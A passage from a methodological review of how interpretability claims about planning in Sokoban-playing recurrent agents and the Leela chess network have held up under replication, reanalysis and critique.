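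Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained 50 copies of each of several small transformers and five copies of each of their GPT-2-small configurations. They matched each head to the head in the same layer of another copy with the most similar attention pattern. In one eight-layer model, the average similarity was close to 1 in the first layer but about 0.7 in the fifth. Middle layers were generally the least stable, and in deeper layers the unstable heads tended to be the more important ones. The residual stream, the running activations that all the heads read from and add to, varied much less between copies. A claim about a single head, like the one Jenner and colleagues found in Leela's layer 12, is therefore less likely to hold unchanged in another copy than a claim about what information the activations contain.

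Whether a mechanism recurs depends on what counts as the same mechanism. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, distinguishes similarity in function, location, timing during training, relations to other components, and position in weight space. He studied four model sizes with nine training seeds each, tracking attention heads that attend to the previous token. These heads appeared after about 1,000 training steps in nearly all the networks, but their locations varied more than their timing.

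In Sokoban, a claim about function would be that a DRC stores future box pushes somewhere and uses them. A claim about location would add that it stores them in layer 2. A new network could store and use future pushes in a different layer, which would support the claim about function but contradict the one about location. *Understanding AI from the Inside* similarly distinguishes weak universality, in which networks converge on the same algorithms, from strong universality, in which they also converge on the same representations. A general claim about planning requires only weak universality, which has more support.

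The directions that encode a feature may also differ between training runs. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) finds that features in separately trained language models match only after a rotation of the activations. A probe trained on one DRC may therefore fail on another that stores the same plan. Researchers should train new probes on each network, using the same procedure, before concluding that the plan is missing.

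None of these studies tested networks for planning, so they show only that variation between seeds is common enough to check for. According to *Position* (2026), researchers who identify a circuit in GPT-2 small typically don't know whether it would also exist in a model trained with another seed.

### Cheaper designs

Reanalysis takes much less compute than retraining. All of Jenner and colleagues' experiments take about a day on one fast GPU. Agarwal and colleagues cite over 1,000 GPU-days for five runs on each of more than 50 Atari games, or roughly four GPU-days per run on one game. Training ten new DRCs on Bush and colleagues' schedule would take 2.5 billion transitions.

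A researcher can reduce the cost in several ways:

- Train many small networks and one or a few large ones, as Bali and colleagues did. If 20 small DRCs all pass, the bound for small DRCs is 86 per cent. The bound for the large network is still 5 per cent if she trained only one, so she needs a reason to think that size doesn't change the mechanism. Testing two or three intermediate sizes would help.
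- Explore one network in detail, then run a short, fixed test on others. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) studies how language models learn to tell apart the meanings of ambiguous words. It examines two models first and then applies the same measurements to nine public training seeds of the smaller one.
- Stop early when a strong claim fails. If at least 90 per cent of networks showed an effect, two new networks would both lack it at most 1 per cent of the time.

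### A scale of replication

"Replication" can mean anything from rerunning a script to a critic running a new experiment. The table orders the main kinds roughly by how much they differ from the original study.

| Kind | What the researcher does | What a success makes unlikely | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the code | Repeats the original analysis on the original weights | Reporting errors and missing steps | Flaws in the method |
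| Reanalysis | Applies new tests to the same weights | Dependence on one probe, measure or filter | Whether other networks show the effect |
| Retraining | Trains new networks by the same recipe and repeats the tests | An accident of one training run | Flaws that the tests share |
| New architecture or task | Repeats the study on a different design or game | An effect peculiar to one design or game | Whether any competent network would pass |
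| A critic's test | Runs a test that a sceptic chose in advance because planning and the rival explanation predict different results | The rival explanation that the test targets | Other rivals, and networks outside the test |

These kinds of replication aren't strictly ordered. A well-supported claim needs both new networks and new tests. A critic's test on the original weights can reveal a lot about that network, but it doesn't show what a new seed would learn. Retraining 20 networks can't, alone, reveal that the probe was too powerful.

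Even rerunning a study's code can be informative. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) uses an AI agent to check interpretability studies by executing their code. In one case, the rerun found overlapping circuits, but a measure of their quality was 0.72 instead of the original 0.66. In another, removing the supposedly important circuit did only 0.73 times as much damage as removing random components, which contradicted the study's conclusion. Many reruns failed because of missing packages or incompatible code, which isn't evidence against a finding. Results also don't have to match exactly. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead recommends that researchers be able to trace how they got a result, measure its variation and avoid conclusions that depend on one seed.

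### Shared authors, filters and code

Replications are less informative when they share a possible source of error. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the probing code has a bug that produces a positive result on any network, positive results from 20 new networks would not reduce that chance. A second program that another group wrote from a description of the method could expose the bug. *Mechanist* (2026) takes this further by giving AI systems only the central claims of 16 interpretability papers and having them design their own tests. However, when such a test fails to support a claim, the AI system may have designed an unsuitable test.

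Data filters can also distort a replication. Jenner and colleagues kept puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. A replicator who reused those puzzles on a new network would include some that the network can't solve, and the network might seem to lack look-ahead for that reason alone. Applying the same rule to the new network would make the comparison fairer, but any bias in the rule would carry over. The replicator should report results on both sets of puzzles and on unfiltered ones.

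In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a group of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and asked them whether it forms plans. The agents had no internet access and were not given the findings of Bush and colleagues (2025). They recovered an average of 8.33 of 11 findings and did better on probes than on interventions. This is a reanalysis with new code, but Chung also co-wrote the original paper, so the two studies may share assumptions about what counts as a plan. The agents' language models date from 2026, so their training data may have included the 2025 findings. But two other systems with similar models recovered at most 19 per cent, so memory alone is unlikely to explain the result.

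The agents did not recover the finding that the network plans both forward from boxes and backward from targets. This is little evidence against the finding, because the score counts only findings that the agents reported and supported, and they may never have tested this one.

### Reading a failed replication

A failed replication counts against a claim only if the new network plays about as well as the original and the same tests succeed on a positive control. Even then, the failure may reflect normal variation between networks. If 80 per cent of networks plan, there is a 49 per cent chance that at least one of three new networks doesn't, so a single failure disproves only the claim that every network plans. Effect sizes vary too. If success rates differ between networks with a standard deviation of 10 points, two networks will differ by more than 20 points about 16 per cent of the time.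 A fall from 60 per cent in the original to 40 in one new network is therefore weak evidence that the original result was wrong.

Repeated failures to replicate an effect in competent networks are more serious, and the conditions under which they occur help to explain them. If the effect appears in the original weights under every test but not in new seeds, it is probably real but specific to that network. If it disappears from the original weights under a different but equally reasonable test, the problem is more likely to be the original measurement. If it appears across seeds but not on a new task, the claim should be narrower. For example, *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026), which studies language models, uses one collection of text for its main experiments and repeats 102 of the measurements on another. One pattern involving line breaks did not recur, and the paper now describes it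 as specific to the first collection.

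## Sokoban: how the planning claims held up

The claim that the DRC plans has four parts: the agent behaves like a planner, its activations contain plans that a probe can read, those plans influence its moves, and it builds them by something like search. Three groups trained their own DRCs to test some or all of this: Guez and colleagues at DeepMind, Bush and colleagues (mostly at Cambridge), and a team at FAR.AI, a research organisation in Berkeley. All three saw planner-like behaviour, but most of the evidence about the algorithm comes from a single FAR.AI network.

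### The original behavioural claim

Guez and colleagues tested five separately trained DRCs on the same 5,000 medium levels and found the gain of about 5 per cent from up to ten thinking steps. They also trained agents on levels with four boxes and tested them on levels with seven. The solve rate fell by 3.5 per cent for DRC(3,3) and by 18.5 per cent for the smaller DRC(1,1), compared with 34 per cent for I2A in earlier work. Their learning curves average five runs unless otherwise stated.

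These behavioural signs of planning don't always occur together. Like DRC(3,3), DRC(1,1) benefits from thinking steps, but it generalises much less well. When both networks were trained on only 10,000 levels, DRC(3,3) solved 6.5 per cent fewer new levels than training levels, and DRC(1,1) solved 33.5 per cent fewer.

The choice of levels also affects the result. To build the medium set, Guez and colleagues trained a DRC(1,1) whose memory they reset at every step, and kept only levels that it failed ten times. A single short pass therefore rarely solves medium levels, so extra computation is most likely to help there. The same memoryless agent solved about 95 per cent of ordinary levels. It would make a good comparison network because it plays those levels well but can't build up a plan over several moves, and has only one recurrent layer for planning within a move. If probes found long plans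 in it too, they would probably be detecting something other than planning.

### Retraining the agent at FAR.AI

For *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, the FAR.AI team trained five networks of each architecture for two billion steps and picked one of each to analyse. The team found replication difficult. The learning curves of DRC(3,3) and the ResNet were compatible with the originals, but DRC(1,1) was less stable and its curve did not match. The developers of Thinker had earlier tried to replicate the DRC, and their version learned more slowly and peaked lower.

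The team also learned from the original group that some of the published parameter counts were typographical errors. The retrained ResNet has 3.1 million parameters and the retrained DRC has 1.3 million, a ratio of 2.4 rather than the 26 implied by the published counts. The ResNet therefore probably had much less extra capacity to learn heuristics than those counts suggest.

The thinking-step effect appeared again in both recurrent networks that the team analysed. Taufeeque and colleagues give the networks' solve rates with and without six thinking steps. The last column, calculated from these rates, shows the share of failures that disappeared.

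| Network | Levels | Without thinking steps | With six | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | Ordinary | 99.3% | 99.7% | 57% |
| DRC(3,3) | Medium | 76.6% | 81.3% | 20% |
| DRC(3,3) | Hard | 42.8% | 49.7% | 12% |
| DRC(1,1) | Ordinary | 89.4% | 92.6% | 30% |
| DRC(1,1) | Medium | 28.1% | 33.9% | 8% |
| DRC(1,1) | Hard | 7.8% | 9.8% | 2% |

The gain of 4.7 points on medium levels is very close to the original 5. Whether thinking helps more on harder levels depends on the measure. For DRC(3,3), the gain in percentage points rises with difficulty, but the share of failures that thinking removes falls. The 57 per cent figure is also imprecise, because it rests on a difference of four levels in the ordinary test set of 1,000.

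The net gain combines better results on some levels with worse results on others. With six thinking steps, the network solved 6.9 per cent of levels that it had previously failed, but failed 2.2 per cent that it had previously solved. It also solved 19.0 per cent of levels with a higher reward than before and 5.3 per cent with a lower one.

### What the agent does with the extra time

The FAR.AI team looked at levels that the network solved only with thinking steps. Without the thinking steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early, which often made the level unsolvable. The corridor levels of Bush and colleagues rely on the same mistake. Two separately trained networks seem to fail for the same reason when they act too soon.

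This doesn't yet show that the agent plans while it waits, because a DRC starts each level with an empty memory and might simply need a few passes to spread information about walls and boxes across the board. For DRC(3,3), however, one pass covers the whole playable area, so if spreading information were all that mattered, the first extra pass should bring nearly all of the benefit. The team found that some levels became solvable only after several thinking steps and that these tended to have longer solutions, which suggests a process that works through a solution bit by bit. In DRC(1,1), the levels that needed more thinking steps did not have longer solutions, so its gain may have a different cause.

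The FAR.AI team looked for plans more directly by training probes on its own DRC to predict the direction of future moves from each square, much as Bush and colleagues had done. On hard levels, the probes reached an F1 of 86.4 per cent for boxes and 72.3 per cent for the agent, and the box probe correctly predicted at least 90 per cent of box moves 50 steps before they happened. While the agent stood still, the decoded plans became longer and more accurate.

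Bush and colleagues found the same improvement in their network. They gave it five thinking steps, which add 15 internal ticks (each one run through the three layers), and decoded its plan after each tick in 1,000 episodes. Macro F1 rose for both the agent's movements and the box pushes. In an appendix, they attribute this to the agent searching deeper.

Both studies score a decoded plan by how well it matches what the agent later does, so a higher score does not necessarily mean a better plan. As any recurrent network gradually settles on a course of action, its activations will predict its behaviour better, even if the course is a bad one. A better test of improvement would be whether each tick increases the share of decoded plans that would solve the level if the agent carried them out.

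### Pacing

The FAR.AI agent sometimes walks in a small circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. The team recorded 13,702 of these cycles on medium levels, most starting in the first five steps. They proposed that the agent paces to gain time to compute.

One piece of evidence is that plans improve faster during cycles, but they also start out worse and so have more room to improve. On hard levels, the probe's F1 rose by 0.96 points per step during cycles, starting from 51 per cent, and by 0.60 points per step at the same stage of other episodes, starting from 68 per cent. In both cases, each step closed about 2 per cent of the remaining gap to a perfect score, so the agent's plans seem to improve at about the same relative rate whether or not it is in a cycle.

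Two interventions are more convincing. Giving the agent six thinking steps at the start eliminated about 75 per cent of the early cycles. When the team replaced a cycle with the same number of thinking steps, the agent followed its original path for at least 30 steps in at least 60 per cent of levels. The extra time therefore seems to matter more than the walking itself.

The team also trained new agents that could stand still, using four different penalties for doing so and three training seeds for each. With a smaller penalty, the agents stood still more often, but the total number of steps spent in cycles or standing still stayed roughly constant. We would expect this if most pacing is deliberate in the sense that training rewards it. The paper describes the solve rate as similar across penalties, but it fell from 70 to 60 per cent, twice the size of the thinking-step effect. A low penalty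 for standing still may have changed these agents in other ways too.

### How plans form: selected examples

Bush and colleagues decoded the agent's plan after each step or tick and drew it on the board as arrows. In one level, the agent first plans a direct route for a box, then switches to a longer one because the direct route is blocked. In another, it reassigns a box to a different target. Other examples show arrows spreading forward from a box, backward from a target, or along several routes at once. Bush and colleagues conclude that the agent's algorithm closely resembles parallelised bidirectional search, in which a program extends paths from both ends until they meet.

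They describe this evidence as qualitative, and their account of bidirectional planning rests on selected examples. The appendices add more examples, including levels without an agent, levels with extra boxes, and levels where walls appear or disappear. Even many selected examples can show only that such plans occur, not how often they occur or how often the agent's plans form in some other way.

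The pattern could also come partly from the probe. A box's first push and its last push onto a target are probably the easiest to predict, because the box and the target are visible nearby. Pushes in the middle depend on more of the route. If the activations gradually become more informative everywhere, arrows would appear first at the two ends and later in the middle, which would look like bidirectional search.

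A researcher could test this by counting how many new arrows extend a chain from a box, extend a chain from a target, or appear on their own. She could then compare these counts with a simulation in which arrows appear in order of how easy they are to predict from the board. Growth from the ends would support bidirectional search only if it were more common than in the simulation. The examples of evaluation need a similar count of how often the agent drops a blocked route and how often it drops an open one.

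Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a DRC trained on Mini PacMan, a maze game in which ghosts chase the player as it collects food. They leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

### A mechanism in the weights

Taufeeque and colleagues returned to the FAR.AI network and looked for the algorithm in its weights. They found that many single channels represent a plan directly, so no probe is needed to read it. In a "box-right" channel, for example, a strong activation on a square means a box there will be pushed right. Of the 59 path channels, 20 represent box movements, 10 the agent's movements and 29 combinations of directions. Some cover roughly the next ten steps, and others 10 to 50 steps ahead.

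In their account, the network builds a plan as follows:

1. The first layers detect boxes, targets and the agent, and activate path channels on nearby squares.
2. The recurrent weights copy this activation to the next square in the same direction. Some weights extend paths forward from boxes and others extend them backward from targets. Weaker weights allow a path to turn, so the network prefers straight lines.
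3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations, which stop the path.
4. The same weights spread negative activations back along a blocked path. This erases its last few steps and allows another route to form.
5. Where short-term plans for one square conflict, the direction with the strongest activation suppresses the others.
6. The agent's channels copy the box routes, shifted by one square because the agent has to stand behind the box. The network then reads off the move for the agent's current square.

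This is much more specific than a probe result, and it makes predictions. The FAR.AI network failed on zig-zag levels larger than 15 × 15, no matter how many thinking steps it had. Taufeeque and colleagues found that activations faded as paths grew longer, and that multiplying the recurrent weights by 1.2 let the network solve zig-zag levels up to 25 × 25.

A simplified calculation shows why this could work. Suppose each extension passes on 80 per cent of the activation, so about 11 per cent (0.8¹⁰) remains after ten squares. Weights 1.2 times as large would pass on 96 per cent, leaving 66 per cent after ten squares. Weights 1.4 times as large would pass on 112 per cent, so activations would grow with distance and wrong paths would be hard to erase. The paper does show a 40 × 40 level in which a factor of 1.4 leaves the plan stuck in a loop, although elsewhere it says this factor helps the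 agent with such a level.

The result is good evidence that fading activations limit the network, because damaging the network would be unlikely to help it solve larger levels. It is weaker evidence for the role of the path channels, because the successful change scaled the recurrent weights of all channels, and scaling only those of the path channels worked less well.

Taufeeque and colleagues also tested the backtracking step. In one level, they made the negative activations at a wall positive, and the network then tried to run a path through the wall. They repeated this in 512 levels, using cases where a square's activation had fallen by more than half after a neighbouring square's activation turned negative. The change prevented the fall in 85.1 per cent of cases for long-term channels and 48.9 per cent for short-term ones. This supports a link between an obstacle and the square next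 to it, but doesn't show how often an obstacle at the far end of a route changes the agent's first move. Measuring that would be a more direct test of evaluation.

Changing path channels directly also affected behaviour, working in 86.3 ± 2.1 per cent of cases for box channels and 53.2 ± 2.1 per cent for agent channels, compared with 82.5 ± 2.5 and 20.7 ± 0.7 per cent for the earlier probes. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that probes pick up channels that merely correlate with the plan. This plausibly explains the large difference for the agent, but the difference for boxes is small enough to be chance.

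### How far the mechanism generalises

Taufeeque and colleagues checked four other DRC(3,3) networks trained from different seeds. An automatic procedure labelled a channel as a planning channel if it predicted future moves in one direction with an AUC above 0.95 (guessing scores 0.5). It found 28 to 36 planning channels in each of the four networks and 38 in the main one. The averaged weights showed the extension pattern in all of them, and most also showed directions suppressing one another.

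The automatic labels are only a rough substitute for the manual ones. The two agreed at an F1 of 73.7 per cent for box and agent channels. Averaging also hides a lot of variation. According to the paper, most of the individual weights for downward box paths in the main network don't have the idealised pattern, though many of those are shifted or slightly extended versions of it. The check also covers only structure. Repeating the interventions on the four networks would show whether these channels have the same effects there.

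The account has gaps even for the main network. Taufeeque and colleagues could not interpret 21 channels or explain how the agent decides when to switch between boxes. Moving an obstacle or the agent by one square sometimes changes the plan for no apparent reason. The earlier FAR.AI paper describes a level in which the agent keeps swapping two boxes on and off the same target. An algorithm that finds a route for each box separately could easily make this mistake, because each route is fine by itself.

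### Comparing the two accounts

| Point | Bush and colleagues | Taufeeque and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training of the main network | 250 million transitions | 2 billion transitions |
| How they read the plan | Linear probes on the cell state | Single channels of the hidden state |
| How paths grow | From boxes and targets, in examples | From boxes and targets, through identified weights |
| How the agent drops a bad route | Examples of revised plans | Negative activations spread back from obstacles |
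| How it chooses between routes | No detailed mechanism | The strongest activation suppresses the others |

The accounts agree on the main points: the plan is laid out on the board square by square, and it grows from both ends. Taufeeque and colleagues mostly add a mechanism to what Bush and colleagues described. The accounts differ in which part of the LSTM layer they examine. An LSTM layer has a cell state, which it carries forward as memory, and a hidden state, which it computes from the cell state and passes on. In the FAR.AI network, replacing the carried-over cell state with its average lowered the solve rate by 21 per cent, while doing the same to the hidden state stopped the network from solving any levels. The two states look similar in that network, so the accounts may not really conflict. Running the same test on Bush and colleagues' network would settle the question.

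The studies also seem to disagree about the agent's own route. Bush and colleagues could steer it very reliably, but the FAR.AI probes for the agent's direction had little effect. Taufeeque and colleagues say that the agent's channels matter only when it isn't pushing a box, and their tests included steps when it was. In the levels that Bush and colleagues used, the agent chooses its route before it reaches the boxes. The results may therefore be compatible, and the FAR.AI team could check this by analyzing steps with and without pushing separately.

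Neither group tested its account on the other's network. The FAR.AI probes partially replicate Bush and colleagues' method on a new network, but the replication isn't fully independent, because FAR.AI adapted the probe design from Bush and colleagues and Adrià Garriga-Alonso co-wrote all three papers about the DRC's internals. A third group could train its own DRC, write its own code, and test both accounts on all three networks.

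The clearest disagreement is about whether the network searches, and it is between findings from the same team, at FAR.AI. In 2024, the team concluded with low confidence that the network does not search. It had found no separate values for competing plans, and the thinking time a level needed was only weakly related to how many positions A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine. Taufeeque and colleagues later described bidirectional search in the same network, after finding a way for routes to compete without a separate value for each.

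Whether this counts as search depends on what "comparing" routes requires. In one test, Taufeeque and colleagues gave the network two partly completed routes, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each with two squares left. The network chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter had two, it chose the shorter. So the network seems to pick whichever route connects first, and usually prefers short routes only because they take less time to complete. It checks whether a route is open, but shows little sign of estimating how good each route is.

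Taufeeque and colleagues nevertheless call the network a mesa-optimiser with a learned value function. This goes further than their evidence. Path activations help determine which route the network takes, but they don't represent the penalty for a longer route, and the paper doesn't identify a separate objective that the network uses to score plans.

### A verdict on each part

The finding that DRCs solve more levels when given extra time to compute is well established. Three groups found it, and the original group shares no authors with the other two. The gain on medium levels was almost the same in the two studies that measured it most directly.

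The claim that the networks contain decodable plans is also well supported. Probes found such plans in two separately trained networks, and an automatic procedure found similar information in four more. Running the same probes on the memoryless DRC(1,1) would still be useful, to see how much of this information any competent player would have.

The causal role of the box plan is fairly well supported. Different interventions worked on two networks, and the FAR.AI box probe had a much larger effect than probes for the next box or next target. The role of the agent's own planned route is less certain, because simple blocking may explain part of the steering results.

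The algorithm is the least certain part. There is good evidence that one network extends routes from both ends and removes blocked ones, and some evidence that four others have the same structure. This is enough to call the algorithm planning if checking whether a route is open counts as evaluating its consequences, but the case is still weak if evaluation requires comparing how good the outcomes are.

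## Chess: how the look-ahead claim held up

Jenner and colleagues and the two studies that followed them most closely ran their causal tests on a single chess network, Leela, whereas the evidence for planning in Sokoban comes from several separately trained networks. The later studies support the finding that Leela represents future moves and uses them in some difficult positions. They also show that the effect depends heavily on the type of position, and that Leela sometimes plays a different move from the one its look-ahead supports.

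### Which positions the claim covers

Jenner and colleagues based their look-ahead claim on about 22,500 of 900,000 Lichess puzzles, keeping those that Leela solves and a much weaker network does not. The weaker network is convolutional and has 390,000 parameters, about 1/280 as many as Leela.

This filter suits their claim, which is only that Leela sometimes looks ahead. A player who can take an undefended queen does not need to look ahead, so including such puzzles would dilute the effect. The filter uses only the networks' outputs. Jenner and colleagues chose its thresholds after inspecting a few puzzles and did not tune them on results from Leela's activations, so they did not select puzzles for showing the effect.

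However, the filter keeps any tactical pattern that Leela has learned but the tiny network has not. Repeating the experiments with a series of stronger comparison networks would show whether the effects persist as the filter removes more of these patterns.

The filter also raises the share of puzzles in which the first two moves land on the same square, from 47 to 83 per cent. Jenner and colleagues suggest that this is because the weaker network does especially badly on sacrifices. Another likely reason is that the filter keeps only puzzles where the weaker network predicts the opponent's reply, and even a tiny network can predict that the opponent will take a piece that has just been offered.

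The effects are weaker where the squares differ, so the reported averages depend on how often they differ. Suppose patching the third-move square lowered the log odds of the correct move by 2.0 where the squares match and by 1.3 where they differ. The average reduction would then be 1.88 in the filtered set, as reported, but only 1.63 in the original set. This reweighting corrects for only one feature of the selection.

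The published descriptions of the filter also differ. Jenner and colleagues give thresholds of 10 per cent for the player's moves and 50 per cent for the reply, while both follow-up studies give 5 and 70 per cent. The difference may not affect the conclusions, but a group working only from the original paper's text could get a different set of puzzles.

### The multi-move pattern objection

In an online exchange with Erik Jenner, one critic argued that all of this evidence fits a network that has memorised multi-move patterns. Under this alternative, described in the first section, h4 matters because it belongs to a stored sequence, not because Leela has worked through the moves.

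According to the critic, algorithms and pattern matchers differ in how they generalise. An algorithm can handle unusual positions, whereas a pattern matcher needs many examples of each pattern to learn which details matter. In the corrupted positions of Jenner and colleagues, moving or adding a single piece can change Leela's choice while hardly affecting the weaker network. This shows that any patterns Leela uses must be quite detailed, but a network with 109 million parameters can store a lot of detail.

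The critic therefore tested Leela on composed chess problems, which differ from positions in ordinary games and have solutions meant to be hard to guess. From 193,704 problems on the website of a German chess problem association, the critic kept 1,895 that followed the normal rules and had exactly one winning move. Most were forced mates in fewer than ten moves. Leela's first choice was correct in slightly more than half of the 1,895 problems.

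Two results seemed to count against look-ahead. People and search programs find long mates harder than short ones, but Leela solved the long ones more often. The critic also checked Leela's value output, which estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. If Leela had found a forced mate, it should have put the chance of a win near 100 per cent. Instead, the average estimate was about 40 per cent in the solved mates, whatever their length, and about 30 per cent in the unsolved ones.

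The result for depth is hard to interpret. The critic's explanation is that short mates probably have more surprising first moves, because the composer has fewer later moves in which to be inventive. If so, the short and long problems differ in how natural the solution looks as well as in length. A mate in eight also takes 15 moves, counting both sides, which is well beyond the range anyone has claimed for Leela. The mates in two would be more informative, because they take three moves, which is within the range that Jenner and colleagues tested.

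Leela's estimated winning chances are better evidence, although they don't rule out occasional look-ahead. Suppose Leela gives a 95 per cent chance of winning when it has looked ahead to the win, and 30 per cent otherwise. An average of 40 per cent would then mean that it looked ahead to the win in about 15 per cent of the solved problems, since 0.15 × 95 + 0.85 × 30 is roughly 40. Even 15 per cent may be too high, because the solved problems may have been better positions for White. The critic found that Leela's estimate fell to almost zero when White was far behind in material, even in problems that Leela had solved.

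The value output may also not reflect everything that Leela computes when choosing a move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* reports one forced mate in two that begins with a queen sacrifice. Leela's policy gives the sacrifice a probability of 36 per cent, but its value output puts the chance of winning at only 8 per cent. After the sacrifice, that estimate rises to 99 per cent. The example shows only that the two outputs can disagree. The policy may have favoured the sacrifice for some reason other than the mate, or the value output may not use what the policy has found.

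A fairer test would pair each problem with a copy in which one piece is moved so that the combination fails. Both positions would have the same material, so a large drop in Leela's estimated chance of winning would be good evidence that it had detected the combination.

### Where the critic and Jenner agree

Jenner replied that many of the composed problems were probably too hard for Leela. It might often find the right first move partly by luck, because the move looks natural, without finding the continuation that makes it work. In that case we would expect a modest estimate of the winning chances. The critic had not tried to exclude such cases, as Jenner and colleagues had with the weaker network.

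The critic had considered that kind of filter but expected the obvious objection that problems a small network fails on might be ones all such networks do badly on. This would be a serious worry if the test counted how many problems Leela solves, but it matters much less if the researcher looks only at problems Leela solves and compares its estimated chances of winning. Filtering the composed problems and repeating that comparison would therefore answer Jenner's point with little extra work.

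Jenner and the critic partly agree. Jenner thinks it quite plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength, and expects most of the network's parameters to store knowledge and patterns. The critic accepts that the results are compatible with a mixture in which look-ahead occasionally helps, but concludes that deliberate calculation can't explain a substantial part of Leela's skill at puzzles. Jenner considers that conclusion too strong.

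Jenner and the critic still disagree, mostly about concepts. The critic expects that at some point in training a network starts to replace stored knowledge with a general algorithm, and doubts that Leela has reached that point. Jenner thinks there is a continuous range from a lookup table to brute-force search, and that Leela is far from both ends.

The critic suggested fine-tuning Leela on helpmates, problems in which both sides cooperate to checkmate one of them. A general look-ahead algorithm should transfer to this task better than ordinary chess patterns do. Jenner also expected Leela to learn helpmates faster than a new network would, but mostly because of the patterns it had already learned, so a positive result would not have shown whether Leela had learned a general look-ahead algorithm. Jenner could not name an experiment for which he and the critic would clearly predict different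 results.

### Different tactics, different mechanisms

Cruz used the same network, with mostly the same puzzles and code, and sorted the puzzles by where the moves land. In a 112 puzzle, such as the rook puzzle (g6, g6, h4), the first and second moves land on one square and the third on another. The table gives the results for three-move lines, counting both sides' moves.

| Type | What happens | Effect of patching the third-move square | Most important attention heads |
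|---|---|---|---|
| 112 | The reply captures the piece that just moved; the third move lands elsewhere | Largest | Head 12 in layer 12 |
| 123 | All three moves land on different squares | Intermediate | None stands out |
| 122 | The third move captures the piece that just replied | Smallest | None stands out |
| 111 | All three moves land on one square | Not separable from the first move | Heads 10 and 13 in layer 11 |

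Jenner and colleagues found that a head in layer 12 carries information from the third-move square back to the first. This head matters mainly in 112 puzzles, and especially when the line ends in checkmate. In those 112 puzzles, patching it lowers the log odds of the correct move by 0.73. In some longer lines without checkmate, another head in the same layer matters more. In 123 puzzles, the third-move square still matters but no single head does, so the information must take other routes.

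This specialisation fits the pattern objection fairly well, because we might expect a general look-ahead algorithm to treat a capture much like any other reply. But Cruz also found signs that Leela reuses the same mechanism at different depths. In lines of type 11223, the third, fourth and fifth moves have the same relationship as the three moves of a 112 puzzle. Patching the fifth-move square has a strong effect in these lines, and the same head carries information from it to the first-move and third-move squares. In type 11233, where the fifth move captures the piece that just moved, the effect almost disappears, as it does in 122 puzzles.

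This kind of reuse is harder to explain as memorisation of whole sequences. Suppose Leela had learned 1,000 short patterns, each linking one of its own moves to the next. A line with four of its own moves contains three such links, which allows up to a billion combinations. Most would never occur in a game, but storing even the common ones separately would be wasteful compared with chaining the short patterns. As the first section explained, chained patterns begin to resemble planning.

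Cruz's evidence is weakest for the long lines, where this argument would be strongest. The 2,200 puzzles with seven-move lines passed a looser filter. In these puzzles, probe accuracy fell with each later move, and for the seventh it was only slightly better than on an untrained network. Patching the seventh-move square had a small effect. "Seven moves ahead" also counts both sides' moves, so the seventh move is the player's fourth.

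The rule about reuse also needs a separate test, since Cruz derived it from the same results that support it. It fits the seventh moves only partly, and the head's behaviour in type 12334 contradicts it. In puzzles where all five moves land on different squares, the opponent's fourth move was harder to decode than the player's fifth. This is hard to reconcile with a simple account of look-ahead, because a program that works through a line move by move would need the reply before it could find the next move. Leela may store replies in a form that the probe reads badly, or it may skip some of them. Cruz concludes that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

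### More than one line of play

Jenner and colleagues had tested only a single line. To look for signs of search, Cruz needed positions with two plausible lines. Leela had to give each first move a probability of at least 30 per cent and assign high probability to the moves that followed. The landing squares had to be distinct enough to tell the lines apart. Only 609 of about four million Lichess puzzles met all the conditions, and the four groups in the published plots contain between 36 and 111 puzzles each.

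Patching the square of the third move in either of the two lines often made Leela more likely to play the first move of the other. Leela therefore seems to hold information about how both lines continue, and this information affects its choice.

A rise in the probability of A when patching weakens B does not establish that Leela compares the two lines. The probabilities of all legal moves must add up to 1, so anything that weakens B automatically strengthens A. Suppose Leela gives each first move a probability of 45 per cent, and patching halves the weight of B before the probabilities are rescaled. The probability of A rises to 0.45/0.775, or 58 per cent, which raises its log odds by about 0.5. This can happen without any part of the network comparing the lines. Cruz found that the head in layer 12 handled the two lines separately in these puzzles, which is consistent with two independent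 calculations whose results are combined only at the output.

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) reach a similar description by another method in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. They replace the attention and feed-forward parts of a Leela network with sparse versions, in which only a few features are active at once, then trace how these features affect one another. They report parallel reasoning and link it to the design of the policy output, which scores every move separately. As in Sokoban, whether this counts as search depends on how much comparison the definition requires.

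Cruz also looked for positions with two different first moves that each force mate by a 112 line. The Lichess database had none, so Cruz composed some. Leela sometimes chose neither mate, even in fairly simple positions. A few handmade positions are weak evidence, but we would expect this kind of failure if look-ahead depended on familiar patterns.

### Solutions that Leela finds and then drops

The most important follow-up, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* by Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, examines positions where Leela gets the answer wrong. They read off its preferred move after every layer using the logit lens, which feeds activations from the middle of the network to the output stage while setting the contributions of the remaining layers to zero. In many puzzles, which they call forgotten puzzles, the correct move was the top choice after some middle layer but not at the end.

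A filter like that of Jenner and colleagues yielded 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones. Leela also had to be able to finish each forgotten combination once the first move was played for it. About 87 per cent of these puzzles involve a sacrifice, and 46 per cent end in checkmate. In 68 per cent, Leela plays a quiet move instead of the solution.

Sandmann and colleagues then repeated the three original analyses:

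- Patching the third-move square had an unusually large effect in the middle and later layers, as it does in solved puzzles, but the effect was smaller.
- Setting the single attention entry from the third-move to the first-move square to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of the puzzles.
- A probe identified the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, against 90 per cent for solved puzzles. Accuracy on an untrained network was also lower for the forgotten puzzles, so these moves may simply be harder to predict.

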